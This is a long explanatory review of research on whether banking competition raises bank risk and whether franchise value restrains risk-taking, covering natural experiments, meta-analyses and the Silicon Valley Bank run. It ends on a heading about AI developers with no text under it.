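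Expected rescues work in the other direction. Corbae and Levine consider a government that has an 80% chance of saving a failing bank and lets managers and owners keep 72% of its value. Banks then take more risk. The subsidy also makes banking more profitable, so the number of banks eventually rises by nearly half, and the extra competition increases risk-taking further. A researcher who looked only at the numbers of banks and failures would blame competition, although the rescue policy had caused both to rise.

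The effect also depends on how competition increases. In Corbae and Levine's model, banks take more risk when more banks are added, but less when lenders outside the banking system compete for savers' money. The model represents these outside lenders by making each additional deposit more expensive to attract. Banks then collect fewer deposits and shrink, and some eventually leave the market. Evidence about one kind of competition may therefore not apply to another.

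Vives argues that capital requirements should be stricter where competition is more intense, and that bank supervisors and competition authorities should coordinate. In his view, even good regulation cannot remove the trade-off between competition and stability. In Corbae and Levine's model, a tight enough limit on borrowing does stop extra competition from making loans riskier. But their model leaves out the losses that banks in Martinez-Miera and Repullo's model must cover with interest from good loans, so it cannot show whether thinner margins would still make well-capitalised banks more fragile.

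### Two questions for the evidence

The three views disagree about whether competition makes banks more likely to fail. If the third view is right, the effect depends on the number of banks already in the market, the profitability of borrowers and the rules, so a single average could hide opposite effects.

They also disagree about whether franchise value restrains risk-taking, and evidence on competition alone cannot settle that question. A bank with wide margins may fail less often because its owners are protecting future profits, as Keeley argued, or because its current profits cover more bad loans, even if its owners are careless. To separate these explanations, researchers have to observe how banks behave when their franchise value changes, as well as how often they fail.

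## Does more competition raise bank risk? Natural experiments and pooled studies

Two of the most careful studies of American banks, one of the nineteenth century and the other of the 1980s and 1990s, found that competition made banks riskier. Other studies of similar reforms from the later period found that banks became safer, and a survey pooling hundreds of published estimates found an average effect close to zero. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the studies measured risk and which banks they followed.

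### Why a correlation cannot settle the question

Suppose competition has no effect on risk. Boom towns attract four banks each and quiet towns only one. Over ten years, 10% of the banks in boom towns fail because the booms turn to bust, compared with 2% in quiet towns. A researcher who compares the towns will still find that banks with more rivals fail five times as often. If the researcher counts the banks after the bust, when some boom towns have only one left, the result may reverse and make concentration look dangerous.

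*Once Upon a Time in the Banking Sector* (2019), a post on the New York Fed's research blog by the economists Mark Carlson, Sergio Correia and Stephan Luck, describes the ideal test, which would randomly vary how hard it is to open a bank in otherwise identical towns. Nobody is likely to run that experiment, so economists look for natural experiments, in which a law or an accident changes competition for reasons unrelated to the health of local banks.

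### A population line in the nineteenth century

American banking law created a natural experiment after the Civil War. A bank with a national charter had to open with at least $50,000 of its owners' money in a town of up to 6,000 people, and at least $100,000 in a larger one. Because this minimum was a fixed dollar amount rather than a ratio to assets, it made opening a bank more expensive without limiting how much the bank could borrow later. About two-thirds of new national banks opened with exactly the minimum, which suggests that the rule kept some other banks from opening.

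A town's legal population was its count in the latest census, and the rule applied only to new banks. When a census showed that a town had passed 6,000 people, its existing banks gained protection from new rivals without having to change anything. Charlotte, North Carolina, grew from 4,473 people in 1870 to 7,094 in 1880, so opening a national bank there became twice as expensive once the 1880 census came out.

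Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022), in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, compared existing banks in towns with populations just above and just below 6,000. They used national banks' balance sheets from 1867 to 1904 and followed the banks for ten years after each of three censuses. The two groups of towns had similar past growth, numbers of banks and access to railways. Larger towns may still differ from smaller ones, so the economists fitted a separate trend on each side of the line and measured the jump in outcomes at 6,000.

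| Outcome over the next ten years | Difference where entry was harder | Average for all towns or banks studied |
|---|---|---|
| New national banks per town | 0.21 to 0.27 fewer | 0.21 |
| Growth of existing banks' loans | 12 to 15 points lower | 27% |
| Existing banks that failed | 7 to 9 points lower | 4% |
| Existing banks' capital as a share of assets | About 3 points higher | 29% |

Protected banks therefore lent less and failed less often. The difference in capital points the same way but is only weakly significant.

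The published estimate for failures, a difference of 8 percentage points, is larger than the earlier ones. Carlson and colleagues reported about 5 points in a 2019 draft and 6 in their 2020 slides. The difference can exceed the average failure rate of 4% because it applies only at the line. It implies that banks just below the line had roughly an 8% chance of failing, while those just above almost never failed. But the main estimate uses only 267 observations of banks above the line. At the average rate, about 11 of them would have failed, so the result depends on roughly ten failures that didn't happen.

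Other economists have checked the study. Calef, Chzhen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comment on "The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability"*, reproduced almost all of the published results and found one minor discrepancy, caused by a coding error. Some findings weakened when they changed the method:

- When they dropped the most extreme 1% of values at each end, the difference in loan growth shrank to between 7 and 9 points and lost statistical significance.
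- When they controlled for the growth of local farming and manufacturing, the difference in new banks fell to between 0.13 and 0.19, and most of the estimates became weak or insignificant. The extra controls also removed many towns from the comparison, which makes this test less informative.

Calef and colleagues reproduced the result on failures but did not run the same tests on it. *A comment on "Effects of Banking Competition"* (2024), a shorter piece from the University of East Anglia, where three of the four economists work, describes the results as mostly stable but sometimes sensitive to the choice of towns and controls.

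### Why the unprotected banks failed more often

Existing banks in easier-to-enter towns lent more even where no new bank arrived. In protected towns, lending slowed soon after the census came out, before any difference in the number of banks could have built up. Carlson and colleagues infer that banks in the easier-to-enter towns were expanding to leave less room for a newcomer. The threat of entry alone changed their behaviour, so counting banks would have missed much of the effect.

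This leaves two explanations for the extra failures. Owners with less franchise value may have cared less about survival, as Keeley argued. Or banks may have grown too fast while trying to keep rivals out, relying more on deposits than on new capital. Carlson and colleagues favour the franchise-value explanation. They note that protected banks were also less likely to close voluntarily in hard times, which suggests their owners expected good profits later. But both explanations could be true, and the study cannot separate them.

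Deposit insurance cannot explain the result, because there was none. The United States also had no central bank to lend to banks in a panic, and bankers had no reason to expect a rescue. Shareholders of a failed national bank could lose their investment and then owe up to the same amount again. They bore far more of their losses than modern shareholders do, yet competition still seems to have made their banks fail more often. One possible reason is that depositors could not see how much risk a bank was taking. Matutes and Vives showed that this can encourage risk-taking even without insurance.

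The result also fits poorly with the U-shaped relation that Martinez-Miera and Repullo predict. More than 95% of the towns had only one or two national banks. In their model, a new competitor usually increases borrowers' caution most in such markets, yet easier entry was associated with more failures.

A new bank above the line had to be larger as well as more expensive to open. Existing banks there may have been responding to the prospect of a larger rival, not only to the lower chance of having one, and the data cannot separate the two effects.

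### Opening the state borders

Modern banks have deposit insurance, capital rules and supervisors, so the nineteenth-century result may not apply to them. The main modern evidence comes from American states opening their borders to each other's banks. The McFadden Act of 1927 had kept almost all banks within a single state. In the 1970s Maine offered to admit banking companies from any state that admitted Maine's, but no state accepted until Alaska and New York passed similar laws in 1982.

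Other states followed at different times, some opening their borders without conditions and others making agreements with particular states. California admitted companies from six states in 1987, from Idaho in 1988, and from Nevada and New Mexico in 1989. A company operating in several states still had to run a separate bank in each. The Riegle–Neal Act of 1994 let companies combine those banks into one network of branches, although states kept some power to restrict new branches.

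Earlier studies usually recorded only the year in which a state first admitted any outside bank. Jiang, Levine and Lin also used distance, because companies are more likely to expand into places near their headquarters. When California admitted Arizona's banks, for example, banks in southern California faced more new competition than banks in the north. Their measure of the competition facing a local bank is

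C = Σ 1 / ln(d)

The sum covers every state whose banks may enter, and d is the distance in miles from the local bank to that state's capital. A capital 100 miles away adds 0.217 and one 1,000 miles away adds 0.145. For a company that owns several banks, Jiang and colleagues averaged the scores, giving larger banks more weight, and took the logarithm.

They applied this to 446 listed bank holding companies from 1987 to 1995. They compared each company with others based in the same state in the same year, and allowed for lasting differences between companies. A recession in California could therefore produce the result only if its effect on Californian banks varied with their distance from the states whose banks had newly been allowed to enter.

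A move from the 25th to the 75th percentile of competition was associated with a 48% rise in the volatility of a company's share price. Tail risk, the average loss on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, rose by about as much. Franchise value fell by 44%, presumably meaning the premium of market value over book value, since a bank whose assets lost 44% of their value would be insolvent. Annual profits fell by about 0.5% of assets.

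Companies that faced more competition also earned a larger share of their income from sources other than interest, such as fees and trading, and became about 12 percentage points more likely to lend to a new customer. In the published version of the study, Jiang and colleagues add that these companies lent to riskier firms. Those firms were smaller and less profitable, according to PolyU's *Does more banking competition actually make our financial system safer* (2026), a summary from Jiang's university.

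### How far to trust the 50% figure

Jiang and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. A state's past bank risk did not predict when it opened its borders. The results held for small companies, for companies that made no acquisitions, and for a longer sample that ran to 2006 and included 837 companies.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The 50% figure is for a move from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the competition measure, which more than doubles the measure. Two companies in the same state and year probably seldom differ by that much, because the formula gives distance a modest weight. The estimate comes from comparing such companies, so the 50% figure extrapolates from smaller differences.

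Share prices can also become more volatile without any change in a bank's loans. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, deposits of 92 and a franchise worth 8, so its shares are worth 16. If its assets lose 1, the shares fall by 6.3%. If competition halves the franchise, the shares are worth only 12, and the same loss makes them fall by 8.3%, so volatility is a third higher. This effect is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because the banks' estimated asset volatility, which adjusts for borrowing, rose by 85%. But that estimate depends on an option-pricing model and on the same share prices. Takeover rumours, which open borders made more likely, could also have moved those prices.

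Jiang and colleagues found no significant effect on volatility or tail risk when they used the simpler measure from earlier studies, which records only whether a state had opened its borders. They conclude that statewide events had hidden the effect. Their own result could depend on their distance formula, but their findings on profits, franchise value and lending make this less likely, because an unrelated cause would have to explain those changes too.

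### Studies that found safer banks

*Entry Restrictions, Industry Evolution, and Dynamic Efficiency* (Jayaratne and Strahan, 1998) found that loan losses and operating costs fell sharply after states let banks open branches statewide, and fell less after states admitted banks from other states. *Competition and bank stability* (Goetz, 2018) also studied the removal of entry barriers and concluded that greater competition made banks more stable.

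One reason for the conflict is that an industry can become safer while each of its banks becomes riskier. Suppose a good bank loses 0.5% of its loans each year, a bad bank loses 1.5%, and they are the same size, so the industry loses 1%. Competition then raises both banks' loss rates by 0.1 percentage points but lets the good bank win customers until it has 80% of the market. The industry now loses 0.8%. Jayaratne and Strahan attributed most of the improvement they found to better banks taking market share from worse ones. Jiang and colleagues compared each company with itself over time, so their estimate leaves out this benefit.

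Carlson and Mitchener's *Branch Banking, Bank Competition, and Financial Stability* resolved a similar conflict in research on the Depression. Because branching forced weak banks out, states that allowed it could have lower failure rates even though banks with branches were more likely to fail than other banks. An insurer that pays for failures cares mainly about the industry's total losses, but a test of whether franchise value restrains owners has to follow individual banks.

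The studies also measured different risks. Jayaratne and Strahan looked at bad loans, while Jiang and colleagues looked at share prices, which also reflect trading losses, thin margins and heavy borrowing. As in Arping's model, a bank could have fewer bad loans and still be closer to failure. Jiang and colleagues distrust accounting figures because banks can manipulate them, but they also associate competition with more honest accounting. If banks had been hiding bad loans before deregulation, more honest accounting should have made reported losses rise afterward, so manipulation does not easily explain why reported losses fell.

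Deregulation let banks diversify as well as increasing competition. Jiang and colleagues cite research by Goetz, Laeven and Levine showing that geographic expansion reduces risk, so a simple comparison of states before and after reform mixes that benefit with the effect of new rivals. The results for companies that made no acquisitions largely avoid this problem, as do those for the nineteenth-century banks, which could have only one office each.

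The reforms also set off a wave of mergers. Managers who feared a takeover may have started lending more carefully, in which case the threat of takeover, rather than competition for customers, would have made banks safer. Mergers also remove banks from the data, so if weak banks sold themselves before failing, the survivors would look safer than the original group.

Some effects of competition also appear sooner than others. New rivals can cut margins quickly, and share prices fall as soon as investors expect lower margins. Replacing bad managers takes longer, and so does finding out which new loans will default. If loan losses fall soon after a reform, banks may have improved, or their riskiest loans may still be too new to have gone bad. Jiang and colleagues' longer sample allows more time for the slower effects to appear, but it ends just before the 2007–09 crisis.

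These differences reconcile only some of the findings. Goetz studied how competition affects the stability of individual banks, so the growth of better banks cannot by itself explain why Jiang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion.

### Banks that offset risk with capital

A bank with riskier loans need not be more likely to fail, because it can hold more capital. Berger, Klapper and Turk-Ariss (2009), in *Bank Competition and Financial Stability*, measured loan risk, capital and overall risk separately for 8,235 banks in 23 developed countries. Banks with more market power had riskier loans, as Boyd and De Nicolò would predict, but were still safer overall, as Keeley would predict, partly because they held more capital. However, the study compared banks with different amounts of market power, so market power may not have caused these differences.

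Berger, Öztekin and Roman (2017), in *How Does Competition Affect Bank Capital Structure?*, studied American deregulation from 1986 to 2014 and found that competition led banks to aim for more capital, not less as we would expect if market power led them to hold more. They estimated each bank's target capital ratio, since banks take time to reach their targets. After the Riegle–Neal Act, targets were about 3.2 percentage points higher in the states with the fewest restrictions on outside branches than in the most restrictive states. The average ratio was 8.9%. Banks below their targets closed the gap mainly by raising new capital.

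The table shows roughly how much this could matter for a hypothetical bank that earns 1% on its assets, holds 8.9% capital and has returns with a standard deviation of 1.5%. It applies Jiang and colleagues' estimates by raising the standard deviation by half and cutting profits by 0.5 percentage points, and then adds the extra capital.

| Situation | Return on assets | Capital | Standard deviation of return | Z-score |
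|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before competition increases | 1.0% | 8.9% | 1.5% | 6.6 |
| More competition, same capital | 0.5% | 8.9% | 2.25% | 4.2 |
| More competition, more capital | 0.5% | 12.1% | 2.25% | 5.6 |

The extra capital makes up for more than half of the lost safety, but not all of it. The calculation is only an illustration, because it combines results from different periods and treats share price volatility as profit volatility.

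Berger and colleagues suggest several reasons why competition might lead banks to hold more capital. Banks that can expand may want money ready for acquisitions. Larger and more efficient banks may find it cheaper to issue shares, or may have more franchise value to protect. The data gave some support to each reason but could not separate them. The last reason would reverse the first step of Keeley's argument. It implies that opening markets made some banks more valuable, whereas Keeley and Jiang and colleagues both found that franchise value fell.

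Extra capital is also an ambiguous sign of safety, because a bank may raise it when its owners or creditors see that its business has become more dangerous. In the nineteenth-century towns, where no rule limited how much a bank could borrow relative to its capital, banks that new competitors could challenge more easily seem to have held less capital, not more. Modern supervision may partly explain the difference between the two periods, but no study has compared them directly.

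### What the pooled studies show

*Bank Competition and Financial Stability: Much Ado About Nothing?* (Zigraiova and Havranek, 2016) combined the conflicting results by converting 598 estimates from 31 studies to a common scale. The average effect of competition on stability was close to zero.

Zigraiova and Havranek also looked for publication bias, which arises when researchers or journals prefer some results to others. Estimates from small studies vary widely by chance, and if those on one side of zero go unpublished, the published average will be wrong. The usual test is whether imprecise studies report systematically different effects from precise ones. They found moderate bias, but the average effect was still close to zero after they corrected for it.

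A later replication reached the same main conclusion, even with a set of 35 studies that the original had not included. It gave less support to Zigraiova and Havranek's explanations of why results differ. Those explanations changed depending on how researchers coded the studies and which statistical method they chose.

An average effect near zero does not mean that competition is harmless everywhere, because opposite effects in different countries could cancel out. Market power and Z-scores also both rise with profits, so if most of the studies compare the two, they share a bias that pooling does not remove, even though it makes the estimate more precise.

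The meta-analysis appeared before both Jiang and colleagues' working paper and Carlson and colleagues' study. These two studies deserve more weight than a typical estimate in the meta-analysis because they more credibly isolate the effect of competition. Given their results, stronger competition more likely than not raises the risk of the individual banks exposed to it, at least in the United States. But the pooled evidence is a good reason to doubt that the effect is typically as large as they found.

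### What a deciding study would need

A better study would use a change in entry rules that regulators assigned at random or nearly at random, and that did not affect banks' freedom to expand elsewhere. It would follow every bank in the affected markets, including those that merged or closed, and report results for each bank as well as total losses in each market. It would also record loan defaults, margins and capital separately. If defaults fell while failures rose, for example, thin margins would be a more likely cause than reckless lending.

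The study would have to be large because failures are rare. Correia and colleagues report that 13% of the American commercial banks that existed between 1935 and 2023 failed during that period. If competition raised a bank's chance of failing within ten years from 4% to 6%, the study would need about 1,900 banks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The two groups together would include most of the banks now operating in the United States.

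The markets would also have to range from monopolies to cities with many banks, because a study of towns with one or two banks would miss an effect that reverses as competition increases. A regulator could create most of these conditions by lowering the capital needed to open a bank in randomly chosen districts. Researchers might then have to wait many years for a crisis to test the banks.

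## Does franchise value restrain risk-taking? Evidence up to 2025

Whether franchise value restrains risk-taking is a separate question from whether competition makes banks riskier. Studies of American banks in the late 1980s and early 1990s found that those with more franchise value behaved more carefully, but two studies from 2025 disagree with each other.

### Valuable banks before 2008

Demsetz and colleagues followed more than 100 listed bank holding companies from 1986 to 1994. They measured franchise value at the start of each year with Tobin's q, and risk by how much the share price moved from week to week during the year. A company whose franchise was worth 5% of its assets had a share price about 18% less volatile than that of a similar company with no franchise value.

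This difference, like Jiang and colleagues' share-price results, could be the result of simple arithmetic. Banks in the sample had, on average, about 6 of capital for every 100 of assets. If such a bank gained a franchise worth a steady 5, its share price would be 45% less volatile even if its owners were no more careful.

The evidence from the companies' accounts avoids this problem. Companies with more franchise value held more capital and spread their lending more evenly between property, consumer, commercial and other loans. But they did not lend less or avoid commercial loans, which are relatively risky, and the effect on capital was small. Extra franchise value worth 5% of assets was associated with a capital ratio of about 6.4% instead of 6%.

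Economic growth may explain even that difference. Saunders and Wilson (2001), in *An Analysis of Bank Charter Value and Its Risk-Constraining Incentives*, argue that when the economy expands, investors expect banks to grow, which raises their franchise value and makes it easier for them to sell new shares. Franchise value and capital then rise together without owners becoming more cautious, and the relation can reverse in a downturn. Saunders and Wilson also present evidence that some franchise value comes from risky activities, so a bank that reduced its risk would lose part of its franchise value.

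Evidence from other countries gave the theory some support. González's *Bank Regulation and Risk-Taking Incentives* studied 251 banks in 36 countries and found that tighter restrictions on banks reduced their franchise value, which increased their incentive to take risks. But governments may also impose tighter restrictions where banks are already risky.

### The most profitable banks in 2008

Before the 2008 crisis, some of the world's most profitable financial institutions bought very large amounts of risky securities, although they had the most to lose. Their reported capital ratios were a poor indicator of the danger. Sarin and Summers (2016), in *Understanding Bank Risk through Market Measures*, note that the investment bank Lehman Brothers reported a capital ratio of 11.6% shortly before its bankruptcy. This was higher than the 8.4% that the six largest American banks had averaged before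 the crisis.

One explanation, from *Bank Profitability, Leverage Constraints, and Risk-Taking* (Martynova, Ratnovski and Vlahu, 2018), is that lenders will lend more to a bank with a profitable core business, and the bank can use the borrowed money to make a bigger gamble. The usual argument assumes that the size of the gamble is fixed.

Suppose banks can borrow to buy securities that earn the bank's owners 10% of the amount invested with probability 0.9, and otherwise make the bank fail and lose its franchise. If every bank can invest 10, the expected gain is 0.9. A bank with a franchise worth 5 has an expected loss of 0.5, so it gambles, while a bank with a franchise worth 10 has an expected loss of 1, so it doesn't. Now suppose lenders let each bank borrow twice the value of its franchise. The bank with the more valuable franchise can invest 20, which raises its expected gain to 1.8 while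 its expected loss is still 1. It now gambles too, and invests twice as much as the other bank.

The effect is stronger when banks can borrow through repos, which are short-term loans secured on securities. Repo lenders have first claim on the securities, so they have less reason to worry about the bank's other risks. *Franchise value and risk-taking in modern banks* (2014), an earlier version of the same work, argues that this matches how banks took risks before the crisis. The three economists designed the model to explain the crisis, so the crisis is not an independent test of it.

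### More capital, but no calmer share prices

Sarin and Summers found that bank shares did not become less volatile after the crisis, even though regulators had made banks hold much more capital, which should have reduced volatility. They calculated that the extra capital should have lowered the beta of the six largest American banks, which measures how strongly their shares move with the stock market, from 1.18 to about 0.75, but in 2015 their beta was no lower than before the crisis. At the next 50 banks, the average capital ratio had risen from 10.3% to 13.4%. This should have reduced the volatility implied by option prices from about 25.5% to 19.7%, but it was 26.8%.

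Insuring the debt of the six largest banks against default also cost about three times as much as before the crisis. Janet Yellen, then chair of the Federal Reserve, suggested that creditors no longer expected the government to rescue these banks. Sarin and Summers reply that the price of preferred shares had also fallen. Preferred shareholders rank below lenders and lost money in the crisis despite the rescues, so a smaller chance of rescue should have mattered less to them. Lower interest rates should also have raised the price of their shares.

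Sarin and Summers think the main cause was a large fall in franchise value, though another possible explanation is that investors underestimated the risks before 2008. A bank with 7 of capital and a franchise worth 6 has shares worth 13, so a loss of 1 reduces their value by 7.7%. If regulators raise its capital to 10 but its franchise becomes worthless, the shares are worth 10 and the same loss reduces their value by 10%.

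This explanation can hold even if owners have not become less careful. Future profits help a bank survive because it can retain them to rebuild capital, or sell new shares to investors who expect them. Sarin and Summers treat franchise value as a source of capital in this way. Their findings suggest that it makes banks sturdier, but Sarin and Summers do not test whether it restrains owners from taking risks.

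Atkeson, Weill and colleagues (2018) divide the gap between banks' market and book values into franchise value and the value of government guarantees. Banks' market value may therefore have fallen only because investors lost faith in the guarantees, while banks' future profits, and so their franchise value, were unchanged.

### Banks lending to the same firm

Duque Gabriel, Li and Uppal (2025), in *The Deposit Franchise and the Risk-Taking Channel of Monetary Policy*, looked for changes in franchise value that banks did not cause. A rise in market interest rates produces such a change, because it makes deposits more profitable for banks with a low deposit beta, the fraction of the rise they pass on to depositors. If franchise value restrains risk-taking, banks with low deposit betas should reduce their risk most when rates rise.

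In their model, a bank can earn extra interest, θ, by making riskier loans. It also earns a spread on deposits of (1 − β)r, where β is its deposit beta and r is the market rate. Its chance of survival is 1 − λθ², where λ determines how dangerous the extra risk is. The bank chooses θ to maximise

(1 − λθ²) × (θ + (1 − β)r)

The table shows its best choice if λ is set so that earning an extra 6% would make failure certain.

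| Deposit beta | Market rate | Spread on deposits | Extra interest from risky loans | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% | 0.8% | 3.2% | 29% |
| 0.2 | 5% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 16% |
| 0.6 | 1% | 0.4% | 3.3% | 31% |
| 0.6 | 5% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 23% |

These failure rates are far too high for real banks, partly because the owners in the example have only one year's profit to lose. Duque Gabriel and colleagues tested the prediction that a rise in interest rates makes low-beta banks reduce their risk more than high-beta banks.

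Duque Gabriel and colleagues used confidential Federal Reserve data on business loans of more than $1 million at 24 large American banking groups. The data contain about 4.9 million quarterly loan observations from 2015 to 2024 and include each bank's own estimate of the chance that a borrower will default within a year. The researchers isolated unexpected changes in interest rates by using market movements in the half hour around Federal Reserve announcements. They estimated the deposit betas from data for 1984 to 2014, so banks' later decisions could not affect the estimates.

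After a surprise rise of one percentage point, the average estimated chance of default fell by nearly 0.08 points, or about a tenth. Most surprises are much smaller, so this figure is an extrapolation. Banks with low deposit betas reduced their risk significantly more than the others, and the difference was still growing two years later. This result comes from comparing banks that lent to the same firm in the same quarter, so changes in firms' demand for loans cannot explain it. Differences in capital cannot explain it either, because the result held when Duque Gabriel and colleagues accounted for them.

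Comparing loans to the same firm creates a different problem, though. Each bank estimates the chance that the firm as a whole will default, which should be about the same whichever bank is lending, so a bank that lowers its estimate more than its rivals may have become more optimistic rather than more careful. Loan write-offs later rose more at banks with high deposit betas, which suggests that the difference was real. These banks also moved more of their assets into the category that regulators consider riskiest, but Duque Gabriel and colleagues treat this only as supporting evidence because they could not account for borrowers' demand.

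The study also cannot show why the low-beta banks became more careful, since either of two motives would produce the same pattern. Their owners may have wanted to protect a more valuable franchise, or their managers may have felt less pressure to earn extra income from risky loans because the banks were already earning more from deposits.

### High market values and thin capital

De Nicolò, who developed the competition-stability model with Boyd, rejects the hypothesis that banks with more franchise value take less risk. In *Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents* (De Nicolò, 2025), he studied American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2023 and found that a higher Tobin's q predicted less capital and a greater risk of insolvency.

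An earlier version, *Bank Risk and Bank Rents* (De Nicolò and Zotova, 2022), covered 1,136 listed banks in 25 advanced economies from 1985 to 2017. It measured each bank's distance to insolvency, which compares the losses a bank could absorb with how much the value of its assets usually fluctuates. A higher q predicted more risk once q was above about 1. The theory should work best in this range, because a bank's market value exceeds its book value there.

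De Nicolò also found that banks with higher rents had higher operating costs. If some of the rents pay for waste, owners have less to protect.

In his models, owners care about future profits, so franchise value does give them a reason for caution, but the banks with the most franchise value may still be the riskiest. When De Nicolò and Zotova fitted two standard models to data, this caution made valuable banks safer only if rents were unrealistically high.

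### Why the two studies can both be right

A high q can reflect many things besides secure profits. Suppose three banks each have a q of 1.05. Customers of the first leave their money there for years at low interest. Investors expect the second to grow quickly by lending to property developers, and expect the government to rescue the third if it gets into trouble. Only the first bank's q gives its owners a clear reason to be careful. De Nicolò himself found that rents from government guarantees raise q. Duque Gabriel and colleagues use a narrower measure, which is how little a bank raises its deposit rates when market rates rise.

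The studies also make different comparisons. De Nicolò asks whether banks with a high q are riskier than others, while Duque Gabriel and colleagues ask how each bank responds when interest rates change. Suppose an ambitious bank with a high q has a 3% chance of failing and a dull bank with a low q has a 1% chance. A rise in the value of their deposit franchises might reduce those chances to 2.5% and 0.9%. Franchise value would have restrained both banks, but the one with the higher q would still be more likely to fail.

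A third difference is that Duque Gabriel and colleagues mainly measure the chance that business borrowers will default, whereas De Nicolò measures the risk that the whole bank becomes insolvent, which also depends on its capital and other assets. Suppose a bank with 10 of capital would lose 5 on its loans in a bad year. If it makes safer loans that would lose only 4.5 but reduces its capital to 8, a bad year would leave it with 3.5 instead of 5, which is closer to insolvency even though its loans are safer.

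Duque Gabriel and colleagues provide better causal evidence, but De Nicolò studies the outcome that matters more to depositors and insurers. Their results are compatible if a strong deposit franchise makes banks lend more carefully, but not by enough to outweigh the other reasons highly valued banks are risky. Even then, a high share price would not be a sign that a bank is safe.

### Silicon Valley Bank

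The deposit franchise is vulnerable to depositors leaving, which ordinary measures of loan risk do not capture. *Deposit Franchise Runs* (Drechsler, Savov and colleagues, 2023) shows how withdrawals can make a bank fail even if none of its borrowers default and it can sell all its assets at market price.

Banks often hold long-term bonds and loans to balance the deposit franchise. When interest rates rise, the bonds lose value but deposits become more profitable, and when rates fall, the reverse happens. Drechsler and colleagues estimate that the rise in rates reduced the value of American banks' assets by about 8%, while the value of their deposit franchises rose from about 0% of assets in 2021 to 11% in early 2023. Until March 2023, bank shares roughly kept pace with the stock market.

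This balance lasts only as long as the depositors stay. If they leave, the bank no longer earns the extra profit on their money but still has the losses on its bonds. The table compares two banks after a rise in rates. They are identical except for where their franchise value comes from.

| | Mostly insured deposits | Mostly uninsured deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Market value of assets | 90 | 90 |
| Owed to depositors | 92 | 92 |
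| Franchise value from insured deposits | 7 | 1 |
| Franchise value from uninsured deposits | 3 | 9 |
| Value to owners if everyone stays | 8 | 8 |
| Value to owners if uninsured depositors leave | 5 | −1 |

Uninsured depositors at the first bank have no reason to run, because the bank would survive even if they all left. At the second bank, their leaving would cause insolvency, so each has a reason to leave if the others are likely to.

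Silicon Valley Bank resembled the second bank. About 90% of its deposits were uninsured, according to PolicyEd, an educational project of the Hoover Institution. Most were business accounts that paid little interest even when market rates rose. The bank had classified many of its bonds as held to maturity, which let it leave their losses out of its reported capital. Selling even some of these bonds would have forced it to record the losses on all of them (Feinstein, Hałaj and Søjmark, 2026, *The not-so-hidden risks of 'hidden-to-maturity' accounting*). In March 2023 the bank announced a large loss on the sale of other securities, depositors ran, and regulators took it over on 10 March.

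Large uninsured deposits were not dangerous by themselves. Citigroup also had many, but it paid close to the market rate on them, so it had little franchise value to lose if they left. Drechsler and colleagues estimate that fewer than 1% of American banks were at risk of this kind of run, mostly those that failed. Erica Jiang and colleagues had estimated about a third. The estimates differ mainly because Drechsler and colleagues count the franchise value of insured deposits, which stay during a run.

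Silicon Valley Bank's very low deposit beta made a run more damaging, because the bank's value depended on cheap deposits that customers could withdraw at any time. Yet the same low beta would have suggested that the bank had a strong franchise and therefore a good reason to be careful. A strong franchise also gives a bank a reason to hold long-term bonds, and the risk from those bonds would not show up in a study of business loans.

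The risk of a run could in theory make owners more careful, since even a modest loss might frighten depositors and destroy the whole franchise. But a bank can't easily remove the danger by choosing different assets. Short-term bonds would protect it from a run when rates rise, but if rates fell far enough, its deposits might no longer earn enough to cover its costs. Drechsler and colleagues conclude that to be safe at any interest rate, the bank needs capital equal to u(1 − βᵁ) of its deposits, where u is the uninsured share and βᵁ is the deposit beta on that share. If half its deposits are uninsured and their beta is 0.6, it needs capital equal to 20% of deposits, far more than most banks hold.

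### Do higher interest rates make banks more valuable?

DeMarzo and colleagues dispute the idea that a rise in interest rates gives banks more to lose. They count banks' fixed spreads on lending as well as the deposit franchise. The table shows their reasoning, using the example of a bank that lends out 100 of deposits that never leave. The bank has a deposit beta of 0.4, spends 1.2 a year on branches and services, and earns a fixed spread of 1.5 a year on its loans.

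| Present value | Market rate of 2% | Market rate of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Spread on deposits | 60 | 60 |
| Cost of branches and services | −60 | −30 |
| Deposit franchise | 0 | 30 |
| Fixed spread on loans | 75 | 37.5 |
| Total franchise value | 75 | 67.5 |

When the market rate doubles, the yearly spread on deposits doubles, but investors discount it at twice the rate, so its present value stays the same. The present value of the bank's costs halves, which makes the deposit franchise more valuable. The present value of the fixed spread on loans also halves, and in this example that loss is larger than the gain on deposits, so the bank's total franchise value falls.

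If DeMarzo and colleagues are right, Duque Gabriel and colleagues cannot explain why banks become more cautious after rates rise simply by saying that the banks have more to lose. Duque Gabriel and colleagues reply that a higher discount rate also reduces the present value of the gains from risk-taking, and that a bank with a low deposit beta still loses more by failing than one with a high beta. The comparison between the two kinds of bank could therefore hold even if total franchise value fell at both.

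The value of euro area banks' deposit franchises depends heavily on interest rates. In a European Central Bank study, *The deposit franchise value of euro area banks*, Pancaro, Passantino and Pietsch (2025) estimated this value for 88 large banks from 2007 to 2024. It was positive when long-term interest rates were above 1.8%. During the years of very low rates, it was negative at virtually all the banks, because deposits cost more to service than they earned. It tended to be higher in countries with more concentrated banking, such as Greece and Cyprus, than in Germany, France and Austria. Pancaro and colleagues suggest that a valuable deposit franchise may discourage risk-taking, but their estimates do not test this.

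### Which profits give owners a reason for caution

A bank's owners have a strong reason to protect its future profits only if those profits would otherwise last and the owners would lose them if the bank failed. Suppose a gamble earns the owners 1.5 on average and raises the chance of failure by ten percentage points. If the bank's future profits are secure and worth 20, the gamble has an expected cost of 2, so the owners turn it down. If there is an even chance that a fall in interest rates or a panic at other banks will destroy the profits whatever the owners do, the expected cost is only 1, so they gamble. The expected cost is also 1 if the profits are secure but the government would let the owners keep them after half of all failures.

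The danger that profits will disappear anyway lowers the bank's share price, so its q falls along with its owners' reason for caution. An expected rescue also gives the owners less reason to be careful, but it raises the share price and therefore q.

A bank's most secure profits come from long relationships with borrowers and from insured deposits that customers rarely move, although the value of those deposits still depends on interest rates. Profits from uninsured deposits are less secure because a panic can end them within days. Profits that investors expect from rapid growth may encourage owners to take more risk, since the bank often has to take risks to earn them.

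## What AI developers stand to lose from a safety failure

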